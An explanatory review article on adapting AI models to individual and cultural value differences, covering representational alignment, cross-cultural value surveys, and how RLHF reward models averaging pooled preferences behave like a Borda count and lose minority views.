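# Adapting AI models to individual and cultural differences in values through representational alignment

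## What does it mean for a model to represent someone's values?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer questions on which people disagree, such as what a grown child owes a parent or when a gift becomes a bribe. Developers train most of these models towards one set of values for everybody. Some researchers instead want to fit a model to the values of a particular person or culture. In part of this work, researchers study how the model represents the world internally, rather than just its answers. They hope that a model that groups things the way a person does will more easily learn what that person cares about.

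A model expresses one set of values because of how it is usually trained, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments by scoring each answer, and they adjust the language model until its answers score well. Because the reward model learns from many people's pooled judgments, it learns an averaged set of values, which may match nobody in the pool. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that this treats variation between people as noise when it is signal.

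### Representations and similarity

A representation is the internal form in which a person or a model encodes things, and it determines which things count as similar. In a neural network, it consists of activations, the numbers each layer computes from an input. For example, each layer of a language model turns the phrase "refuse a bribe" into a long list of numbers, and a different phrase into a different list. Psychologists can't observe a person's representations this directly, so they usually infer them by asking people how similar things are.

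The structure of a representation matters more than its raw encoding. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an old puzzle about colour. What looks red to one person might look green to another, but this would make no practical difference as long as both find red closer to purple than to green. A similarity matrix (or kernel) records this structure in a table with one row and one column per item, where each cell holds the similarity of one pair. These similarities come from a person's judgements or, for a model, from the distances between its activations or from prompting it to rate each pair.

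*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree, though *Representation Fidelity* (2026) notes that the term's meaning varies across the literature. To measure it, researchers often compare two similarity matrices. They drop the diagonal, which compares each item with itself, and one half of the rest, which duplicates the other half because the matrix is symmetric. The score is the Spearman correlation between the remaining entries of the two matrices. Spearman correlation compares rankings rather than raw values, so the score does not fall if one person rates every pair uniformly higher than another does. A score of 1 means that both rank all the pairs in the same order, and a score near 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.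 *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) uses this method to compare models with people, and *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) applies it to word meanings.

A similarity matrix can record that two acts are alike without indicating whether either is good. Representing that judgment requires a value function, a rule that scores each action or answer by how good a given person thinks it is. A reward model is a learned value function, normally for many people at once.

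### Three acts, three people

Here are three invented people's judgments of three acts: refusing an elder's gift, refusing a bribe and refusing overtime. Similarities range from 0 to 1, and scores from −3 (very bad) to +3 (very good).

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, gift and bribe | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Similarity, gift and overtime | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Similarity, bribe and overtime | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
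| Score for refusing the bribe | +3 | −3 | +3 |
| Score for refusing overtime | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Score for refusing the gift | +2 | −2 | −1 |

Ana and Ben have the same similarity matrix, so their representational alignment is 1, but they differ in valuation and disagree about every act. Both think refusing the gift is much like refusing the bribe, because both mean turning down a present that would create a debt. Ana dislikes such debts and thinks employees should help out when work piles up. Ben thinks turning down a present insults the giver, whoever it is, and that employees should keep their evenings free of work.

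Chloe groups the acts differently. She feels obligated to both an elder and a manager, so she sees refusing the gift and refusing overtime as the same kind of failure, and the bribe as something separate. Her ranking of the three pairs differs from Ana's by 2, 1 and 1 places, which gives a Spearman correlation of 1 − (6 × 6)/(3 × 8) = −0.5. She and Ana therefore represent the acts differently, even though Chloe's scores for the bribe and overtime match Ana's.

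This matters when a model has to predict a score it hasn't been given. Suppose it is given someone's scores for the bribe and overtime, and predicts their score for the gift by averaging the two, weighted by their similarity to the gift. For Ana, this correctly gives 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−2) = 2, and the same weights correctly give −2 for Ben. A model that applies Ana's matrix to Chloe also predicts 2, but Chloe's own matrix gives 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1, so the prediction has the wrong sign. Asking Chloe again about bribes and overtime will never correct this error, because she answers those questions exactly as Ana does.

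So Ben requires new scores on top of an unchanged representation, and a few answers from him may be enough. Chloe requires a change in what the model encodes as similar to what, which means collecting her similarity judgements or else asking about so many acts that the pattern emerges. (With three acts anyone would simply ask her about the gift. The trouble lies with the thousands of acts that nobody thought to ask about.)

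Writing about disagreement in general, Oktar and colleagues distinguish divergence, where two agents judge the same thing differently, from misalignment, where they represent it differently. (AI safety researchers more often use "misalignment" for a system with the wrong goals.) Oktar and colleagues use the example of Galileo and Pope Urban VIII, who diverged on whether the sun is at the centre of the world. But early sun-centred and earth-centred models predicted nearly the same positions for the planets, so two astronomers could agree on almost every prediction and still represent the heavens in incompatible ways. Shared data did not necessarily help either. The stars look the same size all year round, and both camps took this as confirmation. Earth-centred astronomers reasoned that a central earth stays equally far from the stars, and sun-centred astronomers that the stars are too distant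 for the earth's orbit to make a visible difference.

A divergence can have either cause, though. Ana and Chloe diverge over the gift, but nobody could tell from that answer alone whether Chloe weighs the acts differently or groups them differently. Oktar and colleagues point out that one exchange can reveal a divergence, while misalignment shows only across a range of judgements. Here, a difference in valuation therefore means only a divergence between people who see the same similarities.

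Real people do differ the way Ana and Chloe do, at least about ordinary concepts. For *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or to a penguin. Participants repeated their own answers 88% of the time, but two people picked at random were as likely to disagree as to agree. The researchers estimate that the meanings of common words have at least ten to thirty variants. Participants wrongly expected others to share their own meanings. The words named animals and politicians, so the study doesn't show how much moral concepts vary in this way. They may vary too. *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* cites research in which the everyday concept of "immoral behavior" differs between Eastern and Western cultures.

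A single fixed matrix per person is also a simplification. *Factors influencing the perception of transactions as gifts or bribes*, by Arntz and Bahník, presented eight scenarios to 521 Americans, who were more likely to see a gift as a bribe if it was expensive, if it was money or if the relationship was purely professional. Ana's 0.8 might well drop if the elder is her grandmother and the gift is a scarf. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) found that context also changes which pictures people judge to be similar. In one example, people who saw a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart next to a picture of a deer picked the canoe as the odd one out, while a model with fixed similarities grouped the two vehicles and picked the dog. Letting the similarities vary with context improved predictions of human choices by up to 15%.

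### Two meanings of "aligning representations"

Researchers use the term "representational alignment" for two rather different approaches. Some try to match a model's similarity structure to people's. Others look for the activations that represent a value, such as honesty, and change them.

The case for matching structure starts from the fact that a model can give the right answers without having the right representation. Muttenthaler and colleagues give the example of two sorting algorithms that return the same list by quite different steps. Oktar and colleagues worry that RLHF, which rewards agreement with human raters, could remove a model's visible disagreements with people but leave underlying misalignment that nobody would notice. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) reports some evidence of such a gap. Models' ratings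 of sentences tracked human ratings fairly well, but their similarity structure matched people's much less closely, and less closely than people matched one another.

The evidence on values is harder to interpret. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people and 12 language models rank the same 140 moral statements, then correlated the human and model distances between statements. With the models' randomness setting at zero, the highest correlation was only 0.176, and several were around zero. These low correlations don't by themselves show that models organise values in an alien way, because the study derived the human distances from differences between people, but each model's distances from differences between ten repeated rankings by that model. These two kinds of difference are not obviously comparable. With the randomness at zero, three of the 12 models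 also repeated their rankings so exactly that there were no distances to compare.

The other line of work is on activations that carry values, and is less concerned with how the whole space of concepts is arranged. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite "representation engineering", in which researchers find a dimension in a model's activations that goes with honest behaviour and then shift the activations along it. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) applies a similar approach to a person's value profile, which lists how much they prioritise each of a fixed set of values. One of the three methods it tests combines prompting with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations without retraining the model.

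In the example of the three acts, steering seems to suit Ben's case better than Chloe's. Adding the same vector to the activations for every act moves all the points together, so the straight-line distances between them at that layer don't change. Later layers can still turn the shift into a change of structure, so this is only a tendency. The two lines of work sometimes overlap. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) finds one vector per value and measures how similar the vectors are. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz sorts ten basic values into four groups, and vectors for values in the same group tended to be similar, though the overall pattern conflicted with the human one in places.

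### Three aims of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment is the aim of making a model reflect the range of human values rather than a single average. Sorensen and colleagues divide it into three aims. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of whether the city should expand car-free streets.

- Overton pluralism means covering the range of reasonable views. The model sets out the case for expanding broadly, for expanding with exemptions and for keeping current access. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable at a given time.)
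- Steerable pluralism means following a view that somebody specifies. If the instruction is to put access for people with limited mobility first, the model answers from that priority and sticks to it.
- Distributional pluralism means matching a population's shares. If 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model gives these answers in these proportions.

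Success at one of these aims does not guarantee success at the others, or even at the same aim for smaller groups within the population. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one with 80% in favour of some option and the other with 20%. A model that swaps the two groups still correctly predicts 50% support overall, but is badly wrong about both groups.

Fitting a model to a single person is a different task again. A model that fits Ana doesn't need to lay out the views she rejects, as Overton pluralism would require. The residents' 50, 30 and 20% split gives the odds of her answer but doesn't determine it. Steerable pluralism comes closest, but there someone states the view to follow, whereas Ana's values mostly have to be inferred from her past choices. Wu and Bodhwani treat personalization as related to pluralistic alignment but separate from it, because predicting one user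 well doesn't show that a system represents disagreement among many. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, instead call alignment with individuals a "maximal version" of pluralistic alignment, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies personalized reward models as steerable pluralism. The methods overlap enough that either classification is defensible, but under both, a good fit to Ana is no evidence of how the model treats Ben.

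### The open question

Wynn and colleagues found that simple learning agents learned human value judgements better, and made fewer harmful choices while learning, when their similarity matrices were closer to people's. But the value scores came from English-speaking internet users in the United States. When the team extended the experiment to ten values, the agents learned the average rating of 20 people. The researchers left "the role of representational alignment in adapting models to individual and cultural differences" to future work.

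If most disagreements are like the one between Ana and Ben, a single broadly human representation can serve everybody, and only the value function has to be personal. If many are like the one between Ana and Chloe, a model that matches average human similarity judgements will generalise wrongly for some of its users, and it will need the similarity structure of the particular person or culture. Judging every pair of acts is a lot to ask of anyone, since even fifty acts make 1,225 pairs.

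## How much do values differ between people and between cultures?

Social scientists have measured values in most of the world's countries, nearly always by asking people how important something is to them or what they would choose. The answers show differences in how much people value things. There is far less evidence on whether people in different places also group things differently, and much of it comes from patterns in text rather than from people.

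### How researchers measure values

Shalom Schwartz, the psychologist whose ten basic values came up earlier, arranges values in a circle according to the motives behind them. Neighbouring values are compatible, so people who prize one tend to prize the other. Values on opposite sides conflict. Someone who cares a lot about following rules, for instance, will tend to care less about making up their own mind. Schwartz later split the ten values more finely into 19, which *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults* sorts into four groups:

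| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction in thought, self-direction in action, stimulation, hedonism | Conservation |
| Conservation | personal security, societal security, conformity to rules, conformity to other people, tradition, humility | Openness to change |
| Self-transcendence | caring, dependability, concern for everyone, nature, tolerance | Self-enhancement |
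| Self-enhancement | achievement, dominance, resources, face (one's public image) | Self-transcendence |

Researchers usually measure values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* describes the current version, in which people read 57 statements about a fictitious person of their own gender, such as "It is important to her to care for nature", and rate how similar they are to that person from 1 to 6. Averaging the ratings for each value gives a profile of 19 scores. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the questionnaire on 53,472 people in 32 language versions. It measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of the groups.

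Values form much the same circle almost everywhere. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) cites analyses from more than 80 countries in which mostly the same values cluster together. Researchers build the circle from correlations across people, placing two values side by side if people who rate one highly also tend to rate the other highly. A person could fit this pattern perfectly without seeing the two values as alike, so finding the same circle in many countries isn't quite evidence that people share a representation of values.

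Comparing countries' average scores is also risky. The European Social Survey uses a shorter version with 21 statements, and according to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, several earlier studies could separate only seven values in its data. Even those seven failed a test of "scalar invariance", which checks whether people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers in every country. When data fail this test, a gap between two national averages may reflect, say, a translation that sounds stronger than the original.

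The World Values Survey (WVS) covers more topics, from religion and politics to the qualities that children should learn. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset that combines the survey's 2017–2022 round with a sister survey in Europe. The dataset contains answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries. Its national samples are representative and typically include at least 1,200 people each. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condense ten WVS measures into a map with two axes. One runs from traditional values (religion, deference to authority, national pride) to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance, trust and political participation. The map places each country at the position of its average resident, so it doesn't show how much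 people within a country differ.

In the Moral Machine experiment, published in 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked visitors to a website whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. They collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Overall, visitors strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The researchers grouped countries by their average preferences and found a Western, an Eastern and a Southern cluster. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes many Asian and Middle Eastern countries. The visitors were volunteers and disproportionately young men, so the national averages describe only part of each country's population.

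### How much of the variation lies between countries?

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, found more consensus than disagreement about values across countries. They used three datasets, each with a different measure of values: students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and World Values Survey respondents in 62 countries. They argued that the consensus refutes strong claims that culture determines values. People nearly everywhere rated values connected with autonomy, relatedness and competence as highly important. Only conformity values seemed suitable for measuring culture as a shared system of meaning. Citing this work, Hanel and colleagues report that a person's country explains on average only 2–12% of the variance in values between individuals.

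Suppose someone has to guess how much a stranger values tradition. The best guess is the average for everyone, or the national average if the stranger's country is known. If country explains 12% of the variance, knowing it reduces the typical error by about 6%, because √(1 − 0.12) ≈ 0.94. If country explains 2%, the reduction is about 1%.

Suppose two countries are the same size, scores in each follow a bell curve, and country explains 12% of the variance. A random person from the higher-scoring country will then outscore a random person from the other about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if the two countries had the same average.

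Later estimates are similar. An analysis of 144,857 workers in 31 language groups found that language group explained 7–17% of the variance, depending on the value. The evidence is mixed on whether values depend more on where people live than personality does. *Personality traits across countries* found that country explained only 1.8% of the variance in personality traits, which would suggest that they do, but the study of workers found no significant difference between values and personality traits.

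Yet a person's answers can reveal their country. Agarwal and colleagues took 500 survey respondents from five countries and trained a simple classifier to guess each person's country from all of their answers. It was right 89.4% of the time, where chance would give 20%. This is compatible with the low percentages above, because small differences add up. In the two-country example, if country explains just 2% of the variance in each of a hundred unrelated answers, the best guess from one answer picks the right country 56% of the time, and the best guess from all hundred does so 92% of the time. With real answers, accuracy would rise more slowly because they overlap in what they measure. Knowing a person's country still doesn't help much in predicting any one of their answers.

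Disagreement within countries is a problem for methods that use WVS averages as the target for a country, since a model could match the average exactly and still suit many residents badly. *Worldwide divergence of values* found this disagreement rising in some places and falling in others, with no general trend.

### Do people link the same acts to the same values?

People who agree on an abstract value can still disagree about what it covers. Hanel and colleagues cite research in which Turkish respondents valued equality as much as other Europeans did but endorsed gender equality less strongly. In most of the other countries, people who valued equality more also valued gender equality more, but in Turkey the relationship was slightly negative. A model that assumed the usual link would misjudge many Turkish users' views on gender equality, even if it had accurately measured their commitment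 to equality.

To see how common such gaps are, Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people at universities in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which a given value matters. Among those asked about "protecting the environment", 62% of the Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in the bin, but only 3% of the Indians did. Contrasts this large were rare, partly because people within each country gave varied examples. The Indian answers were hard to interpret, so the researchers dropped India from their second study.

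In that study, 677 Brazilian and British students saw an act and picked from a list of six values the one it best promotes. For 86 of 137 acts, students in both countries clearly favoured the value the researchers had in mind. The two groups differed sharply on only five acts. One was "living your own life and not following the crowd", which 84% of the Brazilians linked to self-discipline and 83% of the British to freedom. Schwartz's theory places these two values in conflicting parts of the circle. The Brazilians mostly linked travelling to pleasure, and the British mostly linked it to freedom.

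These five cases resemble the difference between Ana and Chloe, who grouped the same act with different acts. They make up less than 4% of the acts, though the researchers used a high threshold, counting only gaps of at least 50 percentage points. Translation could account for some of the five. The study can't show how much individual students differed in how they grouped the acts, because each student saw only one act per value.

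### Do people's concepts differ?

Marti and colleagues, whose animal comparisons came up earlier, did look at individuals. They grouped people who gave similar answers, using a statistical model that adds a cluster only if it improves the fit to the answers enough to justify it. The model also allowed for the same person answering inconsistently, so random slips should not create extra clusters. With about 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. The chance that two random people shared a version averaged 14–70% for the animals and 13–33% for the politicians.

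A second experiment, in which 1,000 people judged whether adjectives applied to the same animals and politicians, gave similar numbers of versions. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but they split on whether seals are graceful. Most agreed that Donald Trump is rich, but not on whether he is interesting. Words like "graceful" and "interesting" are partly evaluations, which makes the larger diversity for politicians hard to interpret. Someone who despises two politicians may judge them similar for that reason, so a difference in valuation can look like a difference in representation in a similarity matrix. The two will be hardest to tell apart on topics where people's values clash.

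In the first experiment, participants estimated that about two thirds of others would agree with them, even on questions where almost nobody did. So we can't rely on a user like Chloe to tell a model that she groups things differently.

Researchers have mostly used text to compare cultures. In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) compared 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages, using numerical representations of words that a program had learned from each language's Wikipedia. For each word in one language, they found the 100 words with the most similar representations, then checked whether the translations of those words were similarly close to the word's own translation in another language. For example, "beautiful" is close to "colourful", "love" and "delicate" in English, but "beau" is further from their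 French equivalents.

The meanings of words for numbers, time and family matched best across languages. Many ordinary words matched much less well, and their meanings were closer between culturally similar societies, even after the researchers controlled for geography and the languages' shared history. But this link with cultural similarity was weakest for words about motion, basic actions, emotion and thinking, and the last two are probably closest to values. The measure is also only a rough guide to what people think, since its correlation with human ratings of how similar two translations are was 0.33 for Dutch and English and 0.29 for Japanese and English.

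The text studies have conflicting findings on whether abstract words, which include words for values, vary in meaning more than concrete ones. Thompson and colleagues found no relationship between concreteness and how well meanings matched, while Lewis et al. (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found that abstract meanings vary more across 35 languages.

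*Where Meanings Converge and Diverge* (Wang, Qin and Liu, October 2026) covers more languages but provides even less direct evidence about people. The researchers fed translations of 196 basic concepts in 81 languages into two multilingual encoders, which are language models that turn text into lists of numbers. They built a similarity matrix for each language and compared the matrices by Spearman correlation. The average correlation between two languages was only about 0.09 in one encoder and 0.07 in the other. Concepts in a "socio-cultural" group matched somewhat better than those for nature and motion, but that group contains colours, numerals, tools and words like "long" and "sharp", so we can learn little about morality from this result.

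Those correlations are more likely to reflect flaws in the encoders than differences between speakers' minds. An encoder that has seen little text in a language will represent that language's words poorly, and the result looks just like a language with an unusual structure. If the correlations did describe speakers' minds, people with different languages would share almost no conceptual structure, which is hard to believe. Wang and colleagues recruited no participants, and they treat their finding as a prediction about human judgements that still needs testing.

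Human ratings give very different results. In *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* (Fu, Chu and colleagues, 2026), 253 speakers of eight languages rated 207 basic concepts on 13 dimensions such as colour, taste, emotion and social content. A pattern common to all the participants accounted for 65.78% of the variance, and language-specific effects for only 4.20%. The remaining 30% is presumably a mix of individual differences and noise. These figures may overstate how much structure people share, because speakers of different languages will agree more easily about whether a concept has to do with taste than about which of two concepts is closer to a third. Climate predicted the differences between languages better than culture did.

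The human evidence suggests that representations vary in a similar way to values, with real differences between cultures but larger ones between individuals. None of these studies of concepts used moral acts, so extending their findings to values is a guess.

### Whom to ask, about what, and how

Most of the studies above measure either abstract values or everyday concepts. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, October 2026) introduces Re3Culture, a dataset that comes closer to the situations in which people consult a chatbot. It covers more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with at least 150 from each country. The researchers screened participants for long familiarity with their culture and recruited across age, gender, region and ethnicity.

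The participants completed a 21-statement Schwartz questionnaire and a second one on cultural dimensions. They then chose questions from a large pool that the researchers had drawn from chatbot logs and existing datasets and filtered with a language model. They could answer a question only if they rated it at least 4 for cultural importance, for distinctiveness and for realism. For each question, they ranked the relevant values, wrote an answer guided by that ranking, and listed inappropriate responses. They worked separately from their personal beliefs and from what they thought their community expected. This produced ranked values and answers for more than 6,000 questions.

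Among four Asian societies, a small random group of people from one culture gave a better estimate of its values than a full sample from one of the other three. The choice of people within a culture also mattered, because demographic groups differed by 0.306 on average in their Schwartz scores, compared with 0.354 between cultures. Three of the four societies share a Confucian heritage, so the four probably differ less than a worldwide sample would. Language models playing members of each culture did worse than small random groups of real people. Their simulated answers varied too little, resembled those of adults under 45 more than those of older adults, and in nearly every culture were closer to what people thought their community expected than to what people themselves believed. Those two perspectives differ even for the same participants, and Yao and colleagues note that existing datasets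 don't separate them.

Yao and colleagues found that participants' questionnaire scores correctly predicted which of two values they would rank higher in a concrete case about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a problem for anyone who wants to steer a model by a value profile. The method may explain part of the weak result, since a language model had to translate the values that participants chose into Schwartz's ten. But priorities also changed with the topic. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction on questions about law and social justice (0.201 to 0.153), but far less on questions about personal life choices (0.115 to 0.361).

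The communities also picked somewhat different situations as revealing of their culture. Singaporeans chose questions on religion and politics about two percentage points more often than the four-country average, and Chinese participants chose questions on family slightly more often. Because participants were looking for questions on which their own culture stands out, the dataset can't show how much cultures differ on ordinary questions.

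RLHF relies on people's choices between answers, which are a weak indicator of their values. Yao and colleagues examined PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, keeping only those about values or controversial subjects. Where people explained their choice, only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the answer's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. Even among the pairs of answers whose values differed most, the share mentioning values was 10.4%. People may call an answer helpful because they agree with it, so the true share is probably higher.

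People can also reach the same conclusion while holding different values. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted media companies held responsible for spreading misinformation, but the first cared about accuracy and the second about public safety and social order. Someone who saw only their conclusions would expect them to agree about a true report that might cause a panic, but they might not.

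Yao and colleagues therefore recommend asking people to rank their values explicitly. A language model judged participants' answers consistent with their rankings in 95.3% of cases, and in 84.5% after the researchers swapped the top two values. Participants were told to follow their rankings, so the high first figure is unsurprising, but the drop suggests that the order carries some information. Rankings were most alike among people from the same culture answering questions on the same topic. They differed more when the culture changed, and also when only the topic changed, so the priorities a community reports about family will only partly apply to questions about work.

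## What is lost when a model learns one averaged set of values?

A standard reward model learns from many people's pooled choices between pairs of answers, so it gives an answer the same score no matter who asked the question. Pooling loses some information about people's values, and would even if those people were perfectly representative of humanity. In practice they are far from representative, so it also matters whose values were averaged.

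### Fitting one score to many people

Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B, the chance that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give each answer 50%, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Each recorded choice adds a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability the formula gave to the answer the person picked. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty.

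Suppose people pick A over B 70% of the time. For that pair alone, the best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap is the same whether everyone picks A seven times out of ten, or 70% of people always pick A and the other 30% always pick B. The formula assumes that people share one set of scores but apply it inconsistently. So when 30% of people firmly disagree, the reward model is fitted as if their choices were mistakes. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who made the choice.

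Ana and Chloe, from the first example, would both pick refusing the bribe over refusing the gift, and refusing the gift over refusing overtime. If each always picks the act she scores higher, their choices are identical, even though Ana thinks refusing the gift is good and Chloe thinks it is bad. Ben would make the opposite choice on every pair. If a reward model were fitted to all three people's choices, its data would show a two-to-one majority on every pair. The model would treat Ben's choices as noise and couldn't distinguish Chloe's values from Ana's.

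### Why the ranking follows a voting rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out which ranking this kind of training produces when people disagree. They assumed unlimited data, with every pair of answers compared equally often. The fitted scores then rank the answers by Borda count, an old voting rule in which an answer earns the share of people who prefer it to each alternative, added up over all the alternatives. (Their version divides by the number of answers, which doesn't change the order.)

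At the best fit, the total wins that the formula predicts for an answer against all its opponents must equal its actual wins, because otherwise changing its score would reduce the penalty. An answer's predicted wins rise with its score, so the answer with the most actual wins must have the highest score.

In this example, 55% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Each cell gives the share of people who prefer the answer in that row.

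| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 |

B wins, although most people put A first. B's fitted score is about 0.53 higher than A's, so the reward model predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, when only 45% do. More data from the same people would not correct this error, because no single set of scores can reproduce all three percentages.

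B is still a defensible choice if one answer has to serve everybody, because everyone ranks it first or second. Majority rule would choose A even though 45% of people rank it last. But B wins only because the comparisons include C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A wins by 55 to 45, so the "average" values of these people depend on which unpopular answers the developers happened to include.

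The rule also gives people a reason to lie about their preferences. If A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, the totals would become 1.10 for A, 0.90 for B and 1.00 for C, and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who rate answers have this incentive, though lying effectively requires a good guess about how everyone else will choose.

The compromise gets worse when one group has far more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. To use invented numbers, suppose that including the information makes an answer 1 point less useful to 80% of users and 20 points more useful to the other 20%. The average effect of including it is 0.2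 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = +3.2 points, yet four out of five comparisons go against it, because comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how much they prefer it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons like these. But it isn't obvious that developers should always want to recover it. They note that giving more weight to strong preferences could also be dangerous, because it would give more influence to people with the most extreme preferences.

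Treating disagreement as noise does little harm when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same pattern for every answer, because Borda count and average benefit then normally give the same ranking. Taste in phrasing might come close to meeting this condition, but values probably don't, because some answers divide people much more than others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured the effect of pooling on a real dataset, in which people judged half of the pairs by which answer was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. They then tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The reward model trained only on the harmlessness judgments scored the harmful answer higher on 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for the one trained only on the helpfulness judgments and 25.1% for the one trained on the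 pooled judgments.

They then fitted models that predict a spread of scores for each answer, and penalised answers with a wide spread. One version cut the rate to 13.4%, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary pooled model. The hidden difference here was in people's instructions rather than their values, but the pooled choices evidently contained traces of the disagreement that were lost in the single score.

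### Choosing after the user is known

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simple case in which 51% of users prefer one of two answers to a subjective question and 49% prefer the other. A model that can't tell users apart can either always give the more popular answer, which leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, or vary its answers in proportion to their popularity, which leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

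They compare this with a model that chooses after learning who the user is. Write z for the probability that a given user prefers the first answer, and E for the average over users. Then

E[max(z, 1 − z)] ≥ max(E[z], 1 − E[z]).

The left side is the success rate of a model that picks the better answer for each user, and the right side is the highest success rate a model can reach by giving everyone the same answer. The left side is never smaller, because a model that adapts to each user can still give everyone the most popular answer.

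How much larger the left side is depends on how users disagree, because knowing who they are helps only when some favor one answer and others favor the other. If 51% of users always prefer the first answer and 49% always prefer the second, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.51. If instead every user prefers the first answer 51% of the time, both sides are 0.51.

The same reasoning applies to partial information, such as a user's country. If 60% of people in one country and 55% in another prefer the first answer, a model given only the user's country will choose that answer for both, so the information doesn't help. This will often happen on single questions, because country explains only a small part of the variation in most values. Knowing the country helps when national majorities differ, although a national average can still hide subgroups that disagree.

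The inequality assumes that the model knows each user's z exactly. A real model has to estimate it, often from very few choices, and a bad estimate can do worse than the popular answer. Barreto and colleagues show that when users all agree, a reward model that ignores identity is often the better choice, because a model that allows for differences will generally need more examples to reach the same accuracy. If the model is meant to work for new users, more choices from the same people also can't replace more people, since the paper's bound on the error shrinks towards zero only as the number of people grows.

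The argument also assumes that success should be measured by what the user prefers. Ben's model would do well on this measure by telling him to accept the bribe. Another assumption is that the sampled people resemble the eventual users, which is doubtful for existing data. Agarwal and colleagues note that developers have historically collected preference data disproportionately from Western, English-speaking people. PRISM, the dataset of chatbot conversations described earlier, covers 75 countries, but over 40% of its participants come from the United States and the United Kingdom.

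### Where models' default values sit

Researchers usually give a model a survey written for people to find out whose values it expresses by default. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of 2,556 survey questions, mostly from the Pew Research Center and the rest from the World Values Survey. The study compared the probability that a model from Anthropic gave each option with the share of people in each country who chose it. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian didn't make its answers closest to those of people in Russia.

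The model's answers also varied much less than people's. In one example from Durmus and colleagues, the question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it. The model was closer to Americans than to Russians, but far more one-sided than Americans are.

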